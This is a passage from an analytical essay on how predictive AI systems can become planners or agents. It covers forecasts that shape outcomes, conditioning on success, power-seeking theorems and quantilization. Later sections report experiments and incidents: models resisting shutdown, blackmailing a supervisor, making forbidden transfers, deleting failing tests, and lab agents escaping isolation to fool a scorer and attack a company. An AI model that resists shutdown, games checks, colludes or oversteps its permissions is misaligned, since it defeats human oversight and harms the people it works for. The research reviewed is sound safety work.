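| Repeated retraining | 10% or 90%, depending on the first forecast | Same as forecast |
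| Most uncertain fixed point | 60% | 60% |
| Fixed point with the least harm | 10% | 10% |

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the fixed point that commits least about the future, so that the choice doesn't depend on its consequences. If that means the most uncertain one, the newspaper would publish 60 per cent when it could honestly have published 10. Ignoring consequences removes the motive for harm, but the choice can still cause harm. Bengio and colleagues would also let the scaffold favour safer fixed points, which seems better here. But the scaffold would then choose an output for its expected effects, which makes the larger system slightly agentic even if the predictor has no goals. That may be acceptable, since people can read and change the scaffold's rule for choosing.

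If there is no fixed point, Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold publish a forecast that comes close to being one. In the intensive care example, the closest is 70 per cent, which again leads the hospital to deny patients extra care. The harm check might not catch this, because it compares publishing an answer with withholding it. If the hospital gives no extra care when it has no forecast, publishing 70 per cent does no more harm than withholding it.

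The approach depends on the predictor answering these hypothetical questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The newspaper can print only one forecast a day, so nobody observes what other forecasts would have caused. Past forecasts provide some evidence, but probably not much about forecasts unlike any seen before.

### Asking about each possible response

The hospital could avoid the threshold problem by asking for the chance of death both with and without extra care. Once the hospital has chosen a response, the forecast for that response doesn't change the outcome, but it can still affect which response the hospital chooses. An honest predictor would report 20 per cent with care and 90 per cent without. The hospital would provide the care, and the predictor's expected squared error would be 0.16. If the predictor falsely reported 95 per cent with care,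 the hospital would withhold the care. Only the forecast without care could then be scored, and its expected squared error would be 0.09. Nobody would find out about the lie, because it concerned an action the hospital didn't take.

Hudson proposes using two predictors and scoring each by how much it outperforms the other. If both are honest, both score zero whichever action the hospital takes, so neither gains from making the outcome more predictable. If one reports 95 per cent with care, the other can report 20. As long as the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast, it provides the care, and the honest predictor scores much higher. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition makes honesty the best strategy while letting the decision maker always take the action it prefers.

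In a simulation with eight possible actions, predictors trained without this competition became good at forecasting the actions the user took, partly by influencing the choice, and worse at forecasting the rest. The user's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than with competing predictors. However, Hudson deliberately let training adjust forecasts for their effect on the user's choice, so the experiment tests the remedy, not how likely the problem is to arise. When Hudson stopped rewarding manipulation in predictors that had already learned it, the manipulation decreased, but it decreased faster when two slightly different predictors competed. The main theorem also assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Two real predictors may share a mistaken belief about an action, and if that belief keeps people from taking the action, neither predictor will lose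 points for it.

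## How asking a predictor for plans turns it into a planner

The hospital in Hudson's example knew its two options and needed only a forecast for each. People with harder problems often don't know their options, so they will want the predictor to suggest one. They can get a suggestion by assuming the problem has been solved and asking, for example, "Given that the factory met its target, what did the managers do?" This is an ordinary question about probabilities, and a predictor without goals can answer it honestly. But the answer is a plan, and its probability depends partly on how well the plan works.

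### Three plans and a monitor

By Bayes' rule,

P(action | success) ∝ P(action) × P(success | action)

The first factor is the chance that people would take the action anyway, and the second is the chance that it succeeds. Conditioning on success means considering only the cases where people succeeded, so it shifts probability towards actions that lead to success. An agent also selects actions by their expected outcomes, but conditioning still gives weight to what people normally do.

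Suppose a factory's managers want to meet a monthly target. There is a 90 per cent chance that they carry on as usual, which meets the target 10 per cent of the time. There is a 9.9 per cent chance that they reorganise the shifts, which works half the time, and a 0.1 per cent chance that they disable a safety monitor that keeps stopping the production line. Disabling it works 99 per cent of the time. The last column below gives the chance of meeting next month's target if someone picks a plan at random, using the probabilities in that row, and follows it.

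| What the user asks for | Carry on as usual | Reorganise shifts | Disable the monitor | Target met next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the managers would do | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 14% |
| What they did, given one success | 64% | 35% | 0.7% | 25% |
| What they did, given ten successes | Almost 0% | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| The plan with the highest success rate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

For one success, we multiply each plan's probability by its success rate, which gives 0.09, 0.0495 and 0.00099. We then divide each result by their total. For ten successes, we first raise each success rate to the tenth power, because the managers follow the same plan for ten months and the monthly results are independent once we know the plan. This reduces 0.99 only to about 0.90, but 0.5 to about 0.001.

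The predictor's answers are honest throughout, and it correctly estimates that hardly any managers would choose the third plan. It has no preference for that plan. A perfect Bayesian posterior would give the same answers. The harm comes from selecting plans by an outcome that leaves out something people care about, in this case a working monitor. Consequence-invariance doesn't prevent this, because it restricts how developers train the predictor, not what users ask it.

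A user who thought of the monitor could ask what the managers did given that they met the target *and* left the monitor on. After ten successes, the predictor would assign a probability close to 1 to their having reorganised the shifts. But this only protects against harms the user thinks to mention. The harm check in Scientist AI has a similar limit, because its designers have to specify the harm.

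Conditioning on a success can favour a rare plan more when the success itself is rarer. If an event has probability *P*, conditioning on it can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/*P*. One success has a 14 per cent chance, so conditioning on it can make the third plan at most about seven times more likely. Ten successes in a row have a chance of about one in a thousand, so conditioning on them can make that plan up to about a thousand times more likely. Modest requests therefore keep the predictor close to what people ordinarily do. But people would most want a highly capable system for things that nobody has achieved, and those requests could make very unusual plans likely.

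### Planning by inference

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning use this connection on purpose, under the name "control as inference". Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts with a model of how actions change the world and a reward for each step. He then adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, which is "yes" with probability exp(reward), where rewards are zero or negative. If actions have certain results and all of them are equally likely in advance, conditioning on "yes" at every step gives

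P(sequence of actions | yes at every step) ∝ exp(total reward)

A sequence whose total reward is five points lower than another's is therefore about 150 times less likely. The most probable sequence is the best plan. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as demanding ten successes instead of one. As the rewards grow without limit, the probability of all but the best plans approaches zero. Levine shows that this limit recovers ordinary reinforcement learning.

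Conditioning can favour reckless plans when results depend on luck. Suppose a safe action always has a reward of −1, while a gamble has an equal chance of 0 or −100. The safe action gets a "yes" with probability exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, and the gamble gets one about half the time. Conditioning on a "yes" therefore favours the gamble, even though its average reward is −50. Levine describes a modification that corrects this, but someone who asks a predictor for plans may not know they need it. If they ask what people did to double their savings in one evening, for example, the answers will mostly involve gambling.

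Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used the same idea to build a system that acts. They trained the kind of network used for language models on recordings of games and simulated robots. Each step of a recording included the situation, the action taken and the total reward still to come. The network learned only to predict the recorded action. To use it, someone enters a desired total reward and the current situation, and the network predicts an action. Ordinary code carries out the action, lowers the target reward by any reward received and runs the network again.

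In the simplest example, the network was trained only on random walks through a graph. When asked for the highest possible reward, it produced the shortest paths to the goal, though its training data included no expert demonstrations. The goal is in the request, since a user can enter 1 to ask for success or 0 to ask for failure. The network is a predictor, but it behaves as an agent when combined with the surrounding code.

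The results also suggest that the first factor in Bayes' rule matters. Chen and colleagues compared their system with networks that didn't see the rewards and so only imitated the recordings. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, and an expert controller would score 100. When trained on recordings from a controller at many stages of learning, their system scored 83 and the imitating network scored 28. When trained on recordings from a single mediocre controller, they scored closer together, at 68 and 64, probably because there was less good behaviour to select. The imitating network in this task was also a simpler kind of network, so conditioning on reward may not explain the whole difference.

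They also tried imitating only the best part of the recordings, from the top 10 per cent to the top 40 per cent. With plenty of data, this often worked about as well as conditioning, which suggests that conditioning was mostly picking out the best recorded behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the approach's central limitation as difficulty with stitching, which means joining good parts of separate recordings into a better whole. So a predictor asked for an unprecedented result may not be able to find a way to achieve it. This limitation may not last, and researchers are still extending the method. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes successors that condition on demonstrations of a task or on future situations, so a user can specify what should happen instead of only a score.

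### Why the best plans often keep options open

The factory example assumed that disabling the monitor works best. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a general reason to expect that the best plans for many goals will include avoiding shutdown.

A robot stands at a junction. The left door leads to a single room, where the robot must then stay. The right door leads to a corridor with two rooms, and the robot can choose which one to stay in. A goal gives the three rooms the values 1, 2 and 3, so there are six possible goals. Going left is best for two of them, and going right is best for the other four. Whenever the left room is best, swapping its value with that of a room on the right makes going right best.

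The theorem generalises this swap. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after a second action. Then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many rearrangements of any reward assignment favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They define power as how well an agent could do on average across many goals. If each room has a random value between 0 and 1, a single room is worth 1/2 on average and the better of two rooms is worth 2/3, so the corridor gives the robot more power.

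An agent that is shut down stays in that state, while one that stays on can usually reach many other lasting situations. For most goals, one of those will be better than shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, replacing the game's usual score with arbitrary rewards. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stays on one final screen, but staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities. Avoiding the ghost is therefore better under most reward functions. The shutdown result assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. An agent that cares only about the next step would not generally have the same reason to keep its options open.

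The theorem concerns which plans are best, so it can apply to a plan even if the system that found it has no goals. If a user asks a predictor for the best way to achieve a lasting result, the answer may well include keeping an AI system running or gaining control of resources. It would include these instrumental goals because they help achieve the user's goal, not because the predictor wants them.

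However, the theorem doesn't show that trained systems seek power, because it assumes a policy that is exactly optimal in an environment with finitely many situations, all of which the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing the goal can readily change the choice.

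Both results count goals, but neither shows that developers are equally likely to choose each one. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good rewards. Even if only a few goals in a thousand favour stopping when a report is finished, a developer might choose one of those few every time. The theorem is therefore a reason to choose goals carefully, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a particular system is to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues also don't claim to know when an agent's search for power would take power away from people.

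### The plan to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that, for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could suggest may be to turn the tool itself into an agent with that goal. Suppose people ask a tool for the most effective plan that stays within their resources. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be smarter than anyone available to carry out the plan. The more capable the tool is, the better the plan of making it an agent becomes.

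The plan need not mention an agent. It might be a complicated project that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. A commenter on the post objected that a tool told to "do X and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent might not stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan may still create an agent.

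This reply is convincing, but someone must still read the tool's suggestion, accept it and build the agent. Armstrong also claims that the tool would be motivated to make people do this and might mislead them about its plan. That doesn't follow from selecting the best plan, unless the tool also chooses its *descriptions* of plans for their effect on the reader, as in Yudkowsky's example of the patient.

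Armstrong said he could show the conclusion in a toy example, and that the harder question was how far it generalised to the real world. The argument holds only if the tool models its own abilities and ranks plans mainly by their success. If the tool also gives weight to what people would normally do, it would recommend turning itself into an agent only if that plan were fairly normal or much better than the alternatives.

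### Asking for a better way

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac tells a story about a model that has no goals and no memory from one answer to the next. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

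The model can produce this program without wanting anything. It only has to predict that a helpful expert would know about such a program and that running it might get more paperclips. If the user ran the program, it might crash or submit many purchases. In Veedrac's worst case, one copy writes code to coordinate the others, the copies store and share their results, and together they become a powerful agent devoted to paperclips. But the story ends with the user reading the code and deciding not to run it.

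Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how effective the answers are, and that agents are only one way to use them. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't solve the problem, because it can suggest calling a different model. If people insist on carrying out the plans themselves, the model might help them build a factory with self-replicating machines, which someone could later misuse. As in the factory example, each request for "a better way" conditions the model on more success and moves its answers further from what people ordinarily do.

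Some very effective answers are harmless, though. For example, the most accurate possible measurement of a bolt is just a number. An effective answer is more likely to be dangerous when it can change many things in the world, as a program or a plan for a factory can. In the discussion under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one critic objected that the post presents an intuition as if it were an argument, and disputed the idea that agency has nothing to do with how strongly a system optimises.

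The objection seems fair about the worst case, because the story doesn't show why the copies would organise themselves. But the first step requires only that a predictor suggest an agent because it would be useful, and that a person then run it. This supports the conversion claim but not the creation claim, since the model in the story never acquires a goal.

### Limiting the selection

If selecting too strongly causes the harm, we could limit how strongly a system selects. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization for this, which is summarised in *New paper* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often people would take each action. It ranks the actions by how well they are expected to achieve the goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random,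 weighted by the original probabilities.

In the factory example, the top 10 per cent of plans consists of disabling the monitor (0.1 per cent) and reorganising the shifts (9.9 per cent). A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore disables the monitor 1 per cent of the time and reorganises the shifts otherwise. The chance of meeting the target rises from 14 to about 50 per cent, a large improvement for a small increase in risk. A user could get a similar result by drawing ten plans at random and following the best one.

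The guarantee holds because a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, or ten times for *q* = 0.1, under any measure of harm that is never negative. Nobody has to identify the harm in advance, which is an important advantage over asking the predictor to leave the monitor on.

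*When to use quantilization* explains why choosing the single best action offers no such protection. A system that always picks one action might pick the one that contains all of the hidden harm. A system that balances success against how ordinary an action is will also tend to settle on one action, so it runs the same risk. Taylor also proved that no method achieves the goal better than quantilizing under the same limit on how much more likely any action may become.

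The most obvious drawback of this protection is lost performance, since a quantilizer usually doesn't pick the best plan. Its users will be tempted to reduce *q*. In the factory example, reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chance of success only from 50 to 55 per cent, but makes the quantilizer ten times as likely to disable the monitor. At 0.001, the chance of success is 99 per cent, but the quantilizer disables the monitor every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting *q* this way can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

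The guarantee also depends on a trustworthy distribution. If 5 per cent of managers would disable the monitor and another 5 per cent would reorganise the shifts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would disable it half the time. Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. A 0.1 per cent daily chance of disabling the monitor gives about a 10 per cent chance of disabling it at least once in 100 days, while a 1 per cent daily chance gives about 63 per cent. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

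The guarantee also fails if hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms in the trusted distribution. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, but if the harmful actions rank higher, a quantilizer might select only those. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is realistic for an AI system with very broad tasks, because its actions can have complicated effects far into the future. In that case, only exact imitation of people keeps a guarantee. If the hidden losses are small and limited, choosing the best action may be better. The post concludes that we need experiments to show whether any important real task falls between these two cases.

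Quantilization also partly answers Armstrong. Building an agent that maximises the goal may be an excellent plan, but if people rarely do that, a quantilizer will rarely choose it. In 2015 this would have been a bizarre plan for almost any task. Companies now routinely turn language models into agents, so a quantilizer based on what people do today would suggest it more often. *Embedded Agency* also points out that if a quantilizer does build another system, it has no special reason to make that system a quantilizer.

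## What happens when a model is given tools and run in a loop

The software that turns a language model into an agent can be very short. It puts the user's task at the start of a document, called the context, and asks the model for the next step. If the model answers with a command, ordinary code carries out the command, adds the result to the context and asks for the next step again. Round *t* of the loop is

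action(*t*) = model(context(*t*))

context(*t* + 1) = context(*t*) + action(*t*) + result(*t*)

Many scaffolds follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning before each action. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) note in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* that the results of these actions enter the prompt as facts and inform the next decision.

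Bengio and colleagues intend to supply any agency that Scientist AI needs through code of this kind.

### Where the goal is stored

Suppose a company uses such a loop to repair a program, and the model only predicts which command an engineer would type next. The prompt states the task, the context records what has already failed, and a line of code keeps calling the model until the program passes its tests. When a command fails, the error message changes the prediction, because an engineer who had seen that message would try something else. The system as a whole works around obstacles, so it counts as goal-directed under the behavioural definition. But each call to the model ends after one command, and the model need not have the goal of getting the tests to pass during any of them.

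The loop's persistence comes from its stopping rule. If each call has a 20 per cent chance of fixing the fault, and each attempt starts afresh, the loop has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 calls. If the fault can't be fixed, but one call in a thousand suggests deleting the failing test, as an occasional engineer might, the loop has an 86 per cent chance of deleting it within 2,000 calls. The command that ends the loop is a draw from P(action | success), the distribution a user gets by asking the predictor what people did when they succeeded. The stopping rule selects for success even though nobody asked the predictor that question. A loop that also accepted "this can't be fixed" as an ending would be much less likely to delete the test.

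Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how much a model's goal depends on its prompt and how much on its history. They had models manage a fictional hedge fund in a simulation where making money and reducing emissions required different investments. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the original instructions to reducing emissions but left the record of earlier steps in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, keeping the old goal from the history, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched.

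A model can also pick up a goal from another model's history. On their own, all the newer models kept to their assigned profit goal for 30 steps, despite messages urging them to consider the environment, while an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted away from it. When Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The effect varied a lot between settings and was different, for example, in a simulated emergency room. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study using long runs, found that agents became more likely to continue the pattern of their own context as it grew longer. We would expect this from something that predicts text, and it means a loop's effective goal can change without anyone changing the task or the model.

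Some researchers have run agents in a loop without giving them a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents with a lasting memory settled into building projects, studying their own methods or writing philosophy. The paper attributes this to training data and the design of the models. The loop also keeps prompting the model for a next step, so activity alone is weak evidence of a goal. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), agents wrote their own goals in ordinary language, and these goals became part of the text that guided later steps.

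*Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents in simulated public services. When the agents had discretion, they mostly read the records and did nothing, and they rarely probed the limits of what they could do. More often, they left work undone or wrote reports that contradicted the records. If tools and a loop were enough to make a model seek control, we would expect more probing.

### Resisting shutdown

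A model working on a task in a loop has a reason to avoid shutdown, since being shut down would leave the task unfinished. The best-known experiment on this is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design. Thirteen leading models solved a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

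Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with the task lowered its rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad points out that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining resistance, and that nothing in the experiment involved serious harm.

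Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a rival explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority. The company's interpretability team built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, even though it had information that this would trigger the shutdown. The model did so in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the others, it tried things such as submitting its answers early, saving its work or reading the shutdown script, so many of these failures fell well short of sabotage.

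When the team warned the model in advance that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, compliance rose to 84 per cent. In the remaining cases, the model's written reasoning was about completing the task or saving its progress, and in 89 per cent of them it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Compliance rose to 100 per cent when the team then stated that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and explained how to comply. It stayed there when the team added that a newer model would replace the model being tested, whose machine would be wiped. Under the original instructions, the model also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied fully in the same tests.

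Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and the team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. But the result is still good evidence against a strong drive to survive. A system that wanted to keep running would have more reason to resist when it faced replacement, and wouldn't comply just because it had finished some maths.

It is weaker evidence against instrumental goals. In the discussion under the post, one critic argued that the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but gave explicit instructions more weight. On this view, developers can add instructions against only the bad strategies they notice. A member of the team replied that a model might avoid shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself.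 The results fit the first explanation, and the team member saw no need to assume the second.

Despite their disagreement, both sides accept that the task in the prompt can lead the system to avoid shutdown. This supports the conversion claim, because a user's goal produced an instrumental goal that the user hadn't asked for. It is weak evidence about whether the model had any goals before it received the task. Clear instructions can resolve the conflict between the task and shutdown, but only if someone foresees it.

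### Newer shutdown tests

A model may also have a good reason to ignore a shutdown request, because someone may have forged it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) let models verify a signature on the request before deciding whether to comply. They inserted the request at various points in recordings of agents doing software work and looked at what each model did next. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven recent models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and a set of real conversations with software developers.

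Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software; 3.6 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and 1.4 per cent of the developer conversations. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without signatures, so the models could not verify a request. In a third test, they hid a fake shutdown request in files or query results that the agent read while working, so stopping was the wrong response. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

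| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

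When models couldn't check whether a request was real, those that nearly always obeyed real requests also tended to obey fake ones. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests but also continued after 23 per cent of the real ones. A high rate of "resistance" can therefore reflect caution about who is giving the order, and the signature check removed most of this resistance.

Some resistance remained even after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In the developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after a successful check. In about a quarter of the failures in these conversations, the model said that the task came first. In one benchmark run, Kimi K3 verified the request but asked to delay because it hadn't yet submitted its fix. When Kimi was told in another message to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it treated this as a reason to hurry. On SWE-bench,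 failures became more common later in the recording, rising from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end. This fits a tendency to finish the work better than a drive to survive, since there is no obvious reason for a survival drive to grow as the work nears completion. The pattern didn't hold on Terminal-Bench, where failures peaked in the middle.

Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify these explanations, and caution that the explanations don't establish what caused the behaviour. Their tests cover only goals that the agent received in its context, and measure only how it responds once a request has arrived. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would score as perfectly compliant.

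Some models protect *other* models from shutdown, which a wish to finish a task doesn't obviously explain. Bengio suspects they learned to do this by imitating people. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models did it more often when they knew about other models in the scenario. The researchers also consider imitation a possible cause, but suggest that the models may instead have a general aversion to harming other agents.

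### Blackmail and permission

The blackmail experiments tested whether an agent would harm someone to protect its position. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude had access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic extended this work in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which found similar behaviour in models from across the industry.

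Blackmail is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding about which instruction comes first. But Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had designed the scenarios to force the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer other options (Fortune, 2025). Claude Opus 4's high rate of blackmail under these conditions therefore shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but it is very weak evidence of how often one would in ordinary use. The models might also have been completing a familiar kind of story, as Anthropic's later research suggested.

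*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeated the experiment with smaller models. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28 per cent of runs and Ministral 8B in 18 per cent. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 3 per cent, and three models never did. The researchers then added three lines to the instructions, telling the agent to use all available information, including personal information, to achieve its goals. The rate rose to 61 per cent for Gemma and 68 per cent for Ministral.

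The model was the same before and after, so changes to the text around it caused the entire shift of up to 50 percentage points. The post concludes that the model already had the capability and that its default behaviour was hiding it. That seems right, but the result is less informative about the model's goals, because the story has only one useful piece of personal information and the new lines come close to telling the agent to use it.

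*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure besides blackmail in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. These case studies show that the failures occur, but not how common they are.

### The same model with and without a scaffold

Researchers need to compare the same model with and without the scaffold to find out what the scaffold contributes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about what it would do poorly predict what it does as an agent. It adds that good behaviour learned with one scaffold may not carry over to another.

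*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on questions from four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in total. A ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the margin Gringras had set in advance for no real difference. The third scaffold, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It often lost the multiple-choice options when it split the question, so the models were answering a different kind of question.

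The averages also hide large differences between models. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points but raised Llama 4's by 19. So a loop can change a model's answers in ways that are hard to predict, but it doesn't reliably make them worse. The benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, and didn't give the models anything to gain by avoiding shutdown or breaking a rule.

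Yu and colleagues tested how two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, handled requests for bank transfers in a simulation, with and without tools that let them act. The rules forbade transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. Given the same prompt and a transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice. With tools, Llama made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of request, and Mistral did so in 0 to 76 per cent.

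Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is a primary driver of misalignment. But the difference between zero and 85 per cent is partly a result of the experiment's design, because a model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer. It is fairer to compare the transfers with what the models recommended when they could only write. Llama never recommended breaking the rules, so its behaviour did change when it could act. Mistral sometimes recommended it even without tools. The forbidden transfers also served the user's request, so this is another conflict between a task and a rule, and it doesn't suggest that either model had plans of its own for the money.

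More capable tools can increase harm without changing the goal. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same harmful requests with and without "skills", harmless procedures derived from earlier runs. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. The share of unsafe runs rose from 52 to 65 per cent. In nearly half of the newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a rule but failed to complete the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed them.

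These comparisons all use models that have had further training after learning to predict text. A better test of the scaffold's contribution would put a base model and its finished version in the same loop, with the same task and shutdown message. Such experiments seem to be rare, and perhaps no one has run one. They would need care, because a base model may continue the text without issuing a usable command, and an example of an agent in the prompt could introduce the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

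The closest evidence is the Decision Transformer, a model trained only to predict, which ordinary code turned into part of an agent. But its tasks were games and simulated movement, where it had no operator to deceive or shutdown to avoid.

### Unauthorised actions by laboratory agents in 2026

In 2026, agents at AI companies took serious unauthorised actions outside fictional scenarios. In the most thoroughly studied case, in July, some agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages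 and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the test contained mistakes that nobody had noticed. They could obtain the answer that was supposed to prove success, but they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They put much of their joint effort into finding a general way to fool the scorer, which led to the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

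In some respects, this resembles the repair loop with a fault that nobody could fix. The agents had to pass a test that they couldn't pass honestly, and they kept trying until they took actions that nobody had authorised. The shared messages also acted as a memory for the whole group. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active, and others divided their assignments further. Some agents risked their own scores in experiments to gather information for the rest. The group could therefore keep working on a project after individual agents had dropped out.

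However, individual models represented the goal and planned for it, so it did not exist only in the scaffold. The agents' written reasoning discussed how to fool the scorer, and some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task before joining it. The finding about the scorer is stronger evidence of what the agents were aiming for than of where that aim came from. The prompt set a task with a test of success, but the aim could also have come from imitating determined human hackers or from any earlier training that rewarded high scores.

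METR's account also has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI analysis that they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing some of the activity. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

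Bengio suggests that reinforcement learning explains much of the behaviour in these incidents. After learning to imitate text, the models practise on problems with checkable answers and on tasks where they use software or deal with people. He argues that they keep behaving after this training as if rewards were still coming. Agents whose goals overlap would then have a reason to cooperate. He presents these as hypotheses, and METR's findings fit them well.

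We can't tell from these incidents what a scaffold would do to a pure predictor, because the models had already received outcome-based training before anyone put them in this loop. The effect of that training can't be separated from the effect of the loop. The shutdown and blackmail results for leading models have the same problem. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish whether this kind of misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

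## Whether goal-directedness grows with capability or with the kind of training

In Palisade Research's shutdown tests, the three most capable models resisted most often. Their resistance could come from goals that capability brings, or from outcome-based training, meaning reinforcement learning that rewards successful results. The most capable models have usually also had the most of this training. Comparing older models with newer ones can't separate the two explanations, because developers tend to increase capability and outcome-based training together.

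If goals come from capability, a sufficiently accurate predictor would acquire them. If they come from outcome-based training, developers could avoid goals by not training that way, though they might give up some useful abilities. It could also be that training supplies a goal and capability determines how well the model pursues it.

### How rewards strengthen behaviour

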